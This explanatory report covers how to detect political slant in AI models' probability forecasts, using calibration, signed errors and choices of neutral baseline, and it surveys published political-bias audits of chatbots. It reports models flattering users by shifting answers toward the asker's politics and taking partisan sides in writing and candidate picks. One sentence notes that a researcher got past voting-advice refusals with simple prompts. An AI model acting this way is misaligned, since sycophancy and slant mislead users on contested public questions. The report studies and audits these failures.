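# Detecting directional slant in AI probability judgments on contested public questions

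## What a slanted probability is

Directional slant is a systematic shift in an AI model's probability estimates toward what one side of a public dispute expects or wants, beyond what the evidence supports. This report covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users can ask these models how likely it is that the governing party will keep its majority, that a higher minimum wage raises unemployment, or that an army will take a city by winter, and get a percentage.

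A single probability is almost no evidence of slant. A party with a 30% chance wins about three times in ten, so a 30% forecast may have been exactly right even if the party won. Detecting slant requires examining the pattern across many answers with a few tools, most of them from weather forecasting.

### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0 and 100%, such as "70% that Party A wins the election". To score it, someone has to resolve the question by declaring, under rules fixed beforehand, that the event happened (1) or did not (0). For example, Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems and people, asked in early 2026 whether OpenAI would file its first registration statement for a stock listing before 15 March. Because the question specifies a document and a date, there is little room to dispute how it resolves.

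A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply, so about 70 of every 100 events it gives a 70% chance should happen. Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), a US Weather Bureau paper, includes an early check of calibration on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

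The same paper introduced what forecasters now call the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. (Brier counted the rain and no-rain probabilities separately, so the original scale runs to 2, double today's for yes/no questions.) The score has a useful property. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

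p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is unavoidable because it comes from the event's own uncertainty. The second is the penalty for stating any probability other than p, so a forecaster gains nothing on average by doing so.

Squaring the error, however, removes its direction, which is needed to detect slant. Signed error, the forecast minus the outcome, preserves it. A 70% forecast has a signed error of −0.30 if the event happens and +0.70 if it does not. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) provides a real example. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Polymarket is a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the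 Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Turek won, so the signed errors are −0.48 and −0.57. Any forecast below 100% for an eventual winner has a negative error, so these errors alone do not show that either source underrated Turek. For the same reason, a list containing only races that Democrats won would make every honest forecaster look biased against Democrats.

### Same score, different slant

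To find a political direction in signed errors, an auditor needs to assign each question a valence: +1 if a "yes" would favour one side, −1 if it would favour the other, and 0 if it would favour neither. An outcome favours a side if that side wants it or predicted it. For example, opponents of a minimum wage rise do not want unemployment to go up, but higher unemployment would support their prediction.

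Slant is the average of v(q − p), where q is the model's estimate, p is the probability the evidence supports, and v is the valence, which converts the signed error q − p into an error toward one side. Nobody observes p, and choosing a stand-in for it is a separate problem. Outcomes are the simplest stand-in, since they average out to p over many questions.

The table below uses invented data. Party A governs, Party B is in opposition, and two models forecast the same ten events. A positive error means the forecast leans toward A, and a negative error means it leans toward B.

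| Event | Valence | Happened? | Model 1 | Error toward A | Model 2 | Error toward A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the capital's mayoralty | +1 | yes | 90% | −0.10 | 90% | −0.10 |
| A wins a by-election | +1 | yes | 80% | −0.20 | 90% | −0.10 |
| Unemployment falls by June | +1 | yes | 40% | −0.60 | 80% | −0.20 |
| A's tax bill passes | +1 | no | 30% | +0.30 | 60% | +0.60 |
| A gains seats in the regions | +1 | no | 60% | +0.60 | 60% | +0.60 |
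| B wins a governorship | −1 | yes | 90% | +0.10 | 70% | +0.30 |
| Inflation passes 4% | −1 | yes | 80% | +0.20 | 50% | +0.50 |
| An A minister resigns | −1 | yes | 50% | +0.50 | 50% | +0.50 |
| B leads the polls in May | −1 | no | 30% | −0.30 | 20% | −0.20 |
| A court voids A's housing law | −1 | no | 50% | −0.50 | 30% | −0.30 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.00** | | **+0.16** |

Both models have a Brier score of exactly 0.15, but Model 2 leans toward Party A by 16 percentage points on average, while Model 1 leans toward neither party. On each row, the outcome fixes the sign of both models' errors, so the errors differ only in size. Model 2 is off by an average of 0.18 when events go A's way and 0.50 when they go B's way, while Model 1 is off by an average of 0.34 in both cases.

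A check that ignored valence would have missed this slant. Model 2's ten forecasts average 60%, and six of the ten events happened. But the model gave an average of 76% to events that favour A and 44% to events that favour B, although 60% of each group happened. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research treats bias (average forecast against average outcome) and accuracy as separate properties, and warns that pooling unlike cases can mask differences between those cases. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that pooled figures for prediction markets can hide large differences in calibration between subject areas.

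In practice, ten questions would be too few to detect slant reliably. With errors of this size, chance typically moves the average by about 12 points over ten independent questions, so Model 2's average of 16 points could easily be due to chance. Over 400 questions, chance typically moves the average by about two points.

The formula for the expected score implies that a slant of ten points toward one party on every estimate adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to a model's Brier score, if the model's other errors are unrelated to party. Across 16 Senate races in 2026, Good Judgment put the superforecasters at 0.086 and Polymarket at 0.101, with Alaska still undecided and counted for the Democrat. The gap is 0.015, so a forecaster could add a ten-point slant to forecasts as accurate as the superforecasters' and still score better than Polymarket.

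### Errors that resemble slant

A model's error rate is separate from the direction of its errors. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about 21,727 US political news articles, using only the article as evidence, and identified the sentences that the article did not support. These made up 7.8% of sentences from GPT-4o-Mini and 21.3% from DeepSeek's 7B model. A classifier then labelled the unsupported sentences as left-leaning or right-leaning, and the left-leaning share was similar in all four models, between 64% and 70%. The direction of the errors therefore probably did not depend on how often the models made them.

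The 64% to 70% level itself is less reliable. The classifier was trained on whole articles, was far from perfect even on those, and was then used to label single sentences. Any bias toward the label "left" would have raised the figure for every model.

Overconfidence means pushing estimates too far from 50%, such as giving 90% where 70% is right or 10% where 30% is right. It has no political direction, but a lopsided set of questions can make it look like slant. If Party A is the 70% favourite in every race on the list and a model gives it 85% each time, every error favours A. Adding races in which B is the favourite removes this apparent slant. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. Most scored worse than if they had always given the base rate, which is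 how often such events happen.

Yes-bias is a tendency to overstate the probability of whatever event the question names. Researchers have measured it in language models too, and Brier's rain forecasters showed something similar without any political motive. If every question reads "Will Party A win?", a yes-bias looks exactly like a slant toward A. Models can also lean toward No. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) put 48 real Swiss referenda to nine leading models, and two of them voted No on 83–94%, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. An auditor who saw only the progressive proposals would have concluded that those two models leaned conservative. Instructions can have a similar effect. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus reminds them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which in an election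 may mean giving extra weight to incumbents.

A sycophantic model adjusts its answer to what the user seems to want, so the answer depends on who is asking. It might give Party A a 60% chance of winning when the user mentions volunteering for A, and 45% when the user mentions volunteering for B. Slant, as this report uses the term, remains when the question gives no hint of the user's politics.

Sometimes a model has less information about one side. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' estimates of the candidates' favourability in the 2024 US presidential election with polls. Many models put 60–80% or more on "favorable" for Kamala Harris, while polls were close to even. Errors were smaller for Donald Trump, around 5–10%, and changed direction with the choice of poll. The paper acknowledges that this resembles a left-leaning error, but suggests that uneven information about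 the two candidates may explain it better than a uniform ideological skew. This explanation is plausible because Harris became a candidate only in July 2024, but the data cannot rule out a slant that affects only one candidate.

### How accurate the forecasts are now

Companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen have built businesses on these estimates. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's running test of forecasting skill. The best of them, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. In April, superforecasters still had a clear lead on those questions, with a Brier score of roughly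 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

The human figures date from a single round in 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a fixed baseline is not a live competitor. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but the institute also concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports the latest result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten still beat every individual bot. The professionals' margin over the bot team was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

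Most of the top systems are specialised systems that combine a language model with news searches and several rounds of estimates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind these specialised systems.

A model can score well on a forecasting benchmark and still be slanted. Benchmarks mix politics with share prices and other data series, and if one question in ten is partisan, a ten-point slant on those questions adds only about 0.001 to the overall Brier score. Some entries also get their accuracy from market prices. Good Judgment reports the ForecastBench team's finding that when the prompt included market prices, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with them. A slant test that shows a model the market price may therefore measure the market's judgment instead of the model's.

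### Three kinds of question

The accuracy record comes from events that resolve, such as elections and inflation figures. Enough of these events make every test described so far possible. Their outcomes still need careful definition. Statistical offices revise their figures, so a question about unemployment has to specify which release counts.

Slant is harder to detect in answers to conditional and causal questions. "If the Democrats win the next election, how likely is a stock market crash?" can resolve only if the Democrats win, and even then no one observes what would have happened if they had lost. A correct answer may also mislead. In an example from Alexander, a bad economy under a Republican president helps the Democrats win and then persists after the vote. A forecaster who expects this should say that a bad economy is more likely if the Democrats win, without believing that Democrats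 harm the economy. An auditor who reads that conditional forecast as a causal claim could mistake sound reasoning for an anti-Democratic slant.

Models have also been weaker at conditional questions. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested models about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. To study causal forecasts, the institute is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Researchers can't rerun an election this way, so tests of real policy questions have to rely on consistency between answers and on what is known about similar past policies.

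Some contested factual questions will not be resolved soon, such as whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident. A probability for such a question describes the state of the evidence. Without a known outcome, an auditor cannot calculate a signed error or Brier score, or check calibration. The auditor can still check whether the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to 100%, or whether an estimate changes when one country's name replaces another's in an otherwise identical question. The auditor can also compare the model's estimate with a reference forecast, such as the median estimate of an expert panel, but a gap between the two may come from the panel's slant as easily as from the model's.

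## What tests of political opinion in AI models show, and what they miss

Most research on political bias in AI models concerns opinions. Researchers ask a model whether it agrees with a policy, have it write about an issue, or ask it whom to vote for, and look for a lean in the answers. The early studies used questionnaires written for people. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) describes two of them. Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Political Compass Test in 2023, and it came out left-libertarian. Santurkar and colleagues found that leading models answered opinion polls more like educated liberal Americans than like the general public. Later studies repeated the result with other models and languages, but also found that the answers could change with the wording.

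### Slant as readers see it

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put thirty political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies, then collected 180,126 pairwise judgments of the answers from 10,007 Americans. Respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's models, which on average were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Models from xAI, which makes Grok, had the second strongest. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later assessment of models released by late summer 2025, in which Grok came out as the most left-wing.

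Democrats also perceived a left-wing slant, though less of one than Republicans did, so partisan sensitivity cannot explain the whole result. But Hall concedes that readers may find a wrong answer neutral and a correct one slanted. For example, an accurate forecast that gives the Democrat a 95% chance in a safe Democratic seat could easily seem partisan to a Republican.

When the study's researchers instructed models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant and trusted the answers more. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", which can make an answer sound fairer without changing any estimate in it.

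### Balance graded by a model

Surveys of this size are expensive, and Hall told Harrison in 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. The AI companies spend less by writing down what a balanced answer should look like and having a model grade answers against that standard. They also have a commercial reason to publish the results. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that a US executive order demands politically unbiased chatbots from companies that do business with the government.

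OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five versions, from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version declares that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, on five faults:

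- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models, and puts the GPT-5 models about 30% lower. Charged liberal prompts skewed answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates from real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. It attributes this partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions, so the figure doesn't show how often political answers are biased. The Washington Post got a very different result with questions that researchers had designed to probe hot-button issues. The model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every one with only left-leaning arguments, according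 to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from two opposing sides, for example with Democratic and then Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. On 1,350 pairs, the even-handedness scores in November 2025 were:

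| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The comparison is not quite even because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. As graders, GPT-5 and Claude gave the same verdict on 92% of pairs. Their overall results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic explains in an appendix that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude failed them.

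Both companies have since replaced these models. Anthropic reports that its newer Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 perform similarly to earlier models on bias and integrity.

Like a Brier score, each company's headline number measures the size of a fault but not its direction. Llama 4's 66% implies that many pairs were uneven, but readers can't tell from it which side got the worse answers.

### Stances in written work

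People often ask chatbots to write something, and the text can take a stance they didn't request. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests (such as "write a blog about"), all drawn from prompts that real users typed. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, and combining these with the requests gives 2.49 million prompts. In November 2024, the researchers ran 636,000 of them on eight models and used another model to classify the stance of each response.

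Even with neutral wording, each model took the same stance in at least half its responses on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, but its usual stance was neutral on 69 of those. The researchers compared the models with voter opinion on only 20 issues, less than a tenth of the benchmark. On those issues, all eight models were much closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

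*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. The team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, took 97 policy propositions from online quizzes that match voters with parties and added ten of its own. Six models wrote on each proposition in 77 formats and three wordings, for a total of 148,302 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts from "only pro" to "only con". Two human coders had not finished the planned check of 540 texts when the paper appeared.

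With neutral wording, GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 propositions, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposition, regardless of the proposition's political leaning. The wording probably explains much of this, since the paper's own example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which encourages arguments in favour.

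Two propositions on gender help separate a tendency to agree with whatever is proposed from a political lean. One would introduce a third legal gender and the other would repeal the Gender Recognition Act, so they are politically opposed. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on the first and +0.79 on the second, which looks more like a tendency to agree than a position on gender. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, the pattern a conservative lean would produce. It was also to the right of the others on several propositions about migration and crime.

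Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to all six models, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The paper presents this as a centrist result, but text that takes no side could also produce it. The paper codes party positions only as ±1 or ±2, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party that held its views least strongly. The measured distances, from 1.45 to 1.92, fall within that range.

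### Told to name a candidate

A much cruder test produced the most lopsided results. On 21 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, the design studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races. It asked each question three times, with web search on, through the developer APIs of OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI), and told the models to give one name without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%.

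*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives counts of the models' picks in US election races. GPT named a Democrat 1,082 times and a Republican 29 times, and refused 313 times. Grok named a Republican 952 times and a Democrat 86 times, and refused 375 times. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) presents these counts as shares of races, but its percentages are shares of the answers that named a Democrat or a Republican. The split is still large when refusals and minor candidates are included, with GPT picking the Democrat in 75% of its 1,437 answers and Grok picking the Republican in 66%.

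OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", and that ChatGPT declines to tell people whom to vote for. Both companies' consumer apps did refuse the question, though Parikh later got past the refusals with simple prompts. OpenAI's point holds for ordinary ChatGPT users, but it matters less for products that other companies build on the developer interface, including forecasting systems.

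Parikh then reran 30 races with search off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24, picked the Republican in one and refused in five. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's lean is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and finds. In the main test, a Christian conservative voter guide turned up in 39% of Grok's answers, while GPT's results relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

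The conclusion about GPT is safer than the one about Grok. Grok may still have a lean without search, because its refusals would hide it. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) of extra input that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Grok's sources also vary. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced the sources five models used for questions about the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok often used the New York Times.

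### The same model under different tests

By this point Grok has been left-wing, even-handed and right-wing:

| Test | Version of Grok | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments by US readers (Hall) | released by late summer 2025 | most left-wing of the major models |
| Paired prompts (Anthropic) | Grok 4 | 96% even-handed |
| Swiss referenda (Barmettler) | Grok 4.20 | No on 45 of 48 proposals, progressive and conservative alike |
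| Swedish writing tasks (Bruinsma and colleagues) | Grok 4.3 | right of the other models on migration, crime and gender |
| Candidate choice, search on (Bot Mutiny) | Grok 4.7 | Republican in 92% of major-party picks |
| Candidate choice, search off (Bot Mutiny) | Grok 4.7 | refused in 27 of 30 races, Democrat in 3 |

Changes to Grok must explain some of this, since almost every row concerns a different version. The Swiss study allows a cleaner comparison because Barmettler gave the same eight models two tests. The first was Smartvote, a 75-question policy questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates also answer. The second was the 48 real referenda, presented with summaries from the government's official booklets.

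On the Smartvote questionnaire, the models agreed most with the left-wing parties and less with parties further right. The average correlation between a party's left-to-right position and a model's agreement with it was −0.77. On the referenda, the average correlation was +0.34, and five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted on the referenda (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55), though eight models are too few to rule out a link. GPT-5.4's votes were consistent across the four Swiss national languages 98% of the time, while Mistral's were consistent only 50% of the time.

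Barmettler reads the referendum results as cautious centrism, but a test intended to elicit opinions can also pick up factual knowledge. The referenda took place between March 2021 and March 2026, the prompt included each one's title and date, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the popular result in 98% of them. If the model had learned many of the results in training, it may sometimes have voted by recalling what the Swiss decided. It would then look centrist whenever the centre parties had been on the winning side.

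### Who the model thinks is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that standard tests partly measure sycophancy toward the presumed auditor. In April 2026 they gave six models the Political Compass Test and more than 1,500 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys, for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70–77% of questions. The researchers then repeated these questions with one added sentence about the asker:

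| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The move to the right was about eight times as large as the move to the left on the paper's main measure, which compares how far the models' answers are from those of each party's supporters. This is partly because a model that already sides with Democrats on three questions in four has little room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel propose that the models also move less to the left because they already treat an undescribed asker as someone on the left. When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 questions, they also asked which option the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time when the prompt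 did not describe the asker, 87% when it described a progressive and 19% when it described a conservative.

The experiment shows that answers change a lot with the asker's stated identity. It is harder to tell how much of the ordinary left lean is flattery. The paper's main statistical argument is that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for the conservative asker (correlation 0.80). But there are only six models, and because the shift is measured from the starting point, a model that starts further left will tend to show a larger shift anyway. Another of the paper's checks suggests that much of the lean would remain for ordinary users. Describing the asker as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American moved answers by at most 0.035 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves call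 the left lean under default prompts real.

The paper also found a flaw in the Political Compass Test. It classifies 36 of the test's 62 statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing, so a respondent who mildly agreed with every statement would score slightly right of centre. The models scored left of centre despite this imbalance.

Few people tell a chatbot which party they support, but ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, measured how this memory affected answers in real accounts. In the last four days before the midterms, 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races let a browser extension ask their own ChatGPT political questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the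 Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with the memory setting hidden. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same, and the repeats let the researchers subtract that variation from the effect of memory.

With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The judges found an outright endorsement in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, so an occasional answer can change much more than the average. The analysis is preliminary, but the average shift is much smaller than the swings in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, probably because nobody stated a party and the answers were open text instead of a forced choice.

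### From opinions to probabilities

None of these tests includes questions about how likely something is. Röttger and colleagues found six clusters of real user prompts about future events, including the date and potential winners of the next British general election, but left them out of the benchmark.

An answer can be balanced in tone and coverage and still contain a slanted probability estimate. Suppose a user asks whether a minimum wage rise will increase unemployment. The model sets out both sides at equal length, in neutral terms and without giving its own opinion, then puts the chance at 60% where the evidence supports 45%. OpenAI's five faults do not include an estimate that is 15 points too high. Anthropic's pairs might expose a model that gave different figures to users on the left and right, but a model that gave everyone 60% would pass as even-handed.

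A model can also show a slant in its voting recommendations without showing one in its forecasts. In the Convovo test, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. These picks would be very poor forecasts, but the prompt asked whom to vote for, and a voter can support a candidate who is certain to lose. GPT could have recommended the Democrat in one of those districts and still given the Republican a well-calibrated 97% chance of winning.

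Treating two parties evenly is a reasonable aim when summarising their platforms but often a mistake when estimating probabilities, because giving each candidate a 50% chance in a safe seat greatly overrates the underdog. If training a model to sound balanced also pulls its probabilities toward 50%, it will underrate the favourites of both parties. This can look like slant when one party has more of the favourites in the races tested.

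Scores on political opinion tests, such as −1.1 on the Political Compass or 96% for even-handedness, also cannot be converted into percentage points of slant in a forecast.

A political lean could still affect a model's probabilities through the evidence it collects. Parikh told TechCrunch that GPT searched more often for Democratic candidates and sometimes ignored their Republican opponents entirely. A forecaster who reads about only one candidate may well misjudge the race, but the direction of the error is hard to guess, since the reading could turn up scandals as easily as good polls. Researchers could have found out by also asking the same models, before 3 November, how likely each candidate was to win in the same 479 races.

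## Choosing what counts as neutral

To measure slant, an auditor compares the model's answers with a baseline that stands in for the probability the evidence supports. The same answer can lean left against one baseline and right against another, so the auditor should choose the baseline before seeing the model's answers.

### What to compare a probability with

Under one candidate standard, a model is neutral if its forecasts are calibrated for each side, meaning that events that favour Party A happen as often as the model predicts, and so do events that favour Party B. The great advantage of this standard is that it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A voter who distrusts every economist and newspaper can still count how many of the events happened. The main drawback is that it requires many outcomes, so it can't settle whether any single forecast was slanted. A model can also meet the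 standard without distinguishing likely claims from unlikely ones. If 40% of Party B's claims come true, a model that gives every one of them a 40% probability is perfectly calibrated on those claims.

Requiring equal accuracy for both sides' claims would catch some of these cases. Suppose the same model can distinguish Party A's strong claims from its weak ones, and correctly gives the strong ones 80% and the weak ones 20%. It is calibrated on both parties, but its Brier score is 0.16 on A's claims and 0.24 on B's, so people who want to know about B's claims get worse forecasts. But some claims are harder to forecast than others. A forecaster who always states the true probability still has an expected score of 0.25 on a toss-up and 0.09 on an event with a 90% chance. If Party B mostly makes claims about close races, even a faultless model will score worse on B's claims. A developer could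 also achieve equal accuracy by making the better forecasts worse.

An auditor can define neutral as the midpoint between partisans by asking people on each side for a probability and taking the number halfway between the two sides' typical answers. This gives both sides equal weight and requires no known outcomes, so it works even for disputes that may never resolve, such as the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic. But there is no reason to expect the evidence to point halfway between the two sides. The method also rewards exaggeration, since a side that raises its stated probability from 80% to 100% moves the midpoint by ten points without producing new evidence.

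Neutrality can also be defined by a market price or an expert consensus, which relies on a record of accuracy instead of political symmetry. Traders lose money when they are wrong, experts know things that partisans don't, and both can supply a number long before the outcome. But these sources can have slants of their own, and they often disagree. In Iowa's 2026 Senate race, superforecasters put the Democrat's chance of winning at 52%, while Polymarket put it at 43%. A model's estimate of 48% would have leaned Republican compared with the superforecasters' and Democratic compared with Polymarket's.

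A model can also decline to give a number. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, rate refusal as safe, clear and fair, but of little use to the person asking. They add that a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased as a system, even though no single refusal is. If a model forecasts recessions under Republican presidents but declines to do so under Democratic ones, comparing its numbers won't reveal the slant. An auditor therefore has to count refusals for each side as well as score the answers.

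### Approval by both sides

The remaining option is to let the two sides judge. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a way to do this in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), after rejecting two simpler ideas.

The first definition of neutrality is that a model should never change anyone's mind. In an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, conversations with several models made people more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Developers could train a model to have no such effect, but it would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts gave users a reason to reconsider. Stray concludes that a shift in opinion is not by itself evidence of bias. This also applies to forecasts, since a user who expects a landslide should reconsider on seeing a well-founded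 probability of 45%.

The second idea is that a model should simply be objective. Stray counters that writers can mislead with true facts through their selection and framing. This objection matters less for a probability, which leaves no room for selective quotation, but it still applies to whoever chooses the questions.

Stray's own proposal is "maximum equal approval". It turns Wikipedia's policy on neutral writing, which asks whether the main parties to a dispute would agree that an article presents their views accurately, into a measurement:

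1. Identify the sides in the dispute. They need not be left and right, and a view counts if many people hold it or if it has consequences for many people. Stray thinks the practical limit may be three to five groups.
2. Write several possible answers.
3. Show the answers to people on each side and ask whether each one fairly represents their view, among others. They can say yes to an answer they would not have written themselves.
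4. Keep the answers that the same share of each side approves.
5. Choose the one with the highest approval.

For example, suppose 70% of the left and 20% of the right approve of one answer, 45% of each side approve of a second, and 15% of each side approve of a third. The method picks the second answer. Surveying people about every answer would be slow, so Stray suggests training a model to predict each side's approval. Approval may be low on the most bitter topics, because partisans tend to see even careful coverage as hostile. Stray speculates that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side.

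The method's third step works poorly for single numbers. Readers can approve of an essay that presents several views even if they disagree with half of it, but a probability such as 45% expresses only one view. Partisans can judge whether it represents theirs only by comparing it with their own estimate, so the method becomes a complicated way to find a midpoint between their estimates.

Suppose that estimates on the left range evenly from 60% to 100%, estimates on the right range evenly from 10% to 50%, and everyone approves of any number within 15 points of their own. The winner is 55%, the midpoint, which 25% of each side approves of. If everyone on the right stated a number ten points lower, the winner would fall to 50%.

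Which sides are included also matters more for a probability estimate than for an essay. Stray would include the best arguments for a flat earth when answering a flat-earther, in the hope that the arguments for a round one would prove more convincing. That adds a paragraph to the answer, whereas giving the flat-earther's estimate equal weight would put the probability of a round earth near 50%.

Stray recommends the method as a default "absent other knowledge", but for many forecasts there is other knowledge, such as base rates, market prices and eventually the outcome. The method does still apply to the explanation that accompanies the number. A model could answer 45% and then give the best reasons for a higher and a lower figure. Both sides could approve of that explanation even if they disagreed with the figure. The auditor could survey both sides about the explanation and check the figure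 against outcomes.

### Is full neutrality possible?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are a political position too. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can verify neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Another obstacle is technical, since models learn from data and ratings that people produced. Their answers are also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

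Much of this argument weakens when the answer is a probability for an event whose outcome will become known. If 45% of such events happen, 45% is the correct forecast, even if it falls between the left's estimate and the right's. An auditor can check the forecast without knowing what the developer intended or how users reacted. The auditor can also reduce the effect of randomness by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers.

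The argument still applies to the choice of questions and to claims that will never resolve. An auditor who asks about crime and border crossings instead of poverty and carbon emissions has decided whose concerns to test, and no outcome can show that this decision was neutral.

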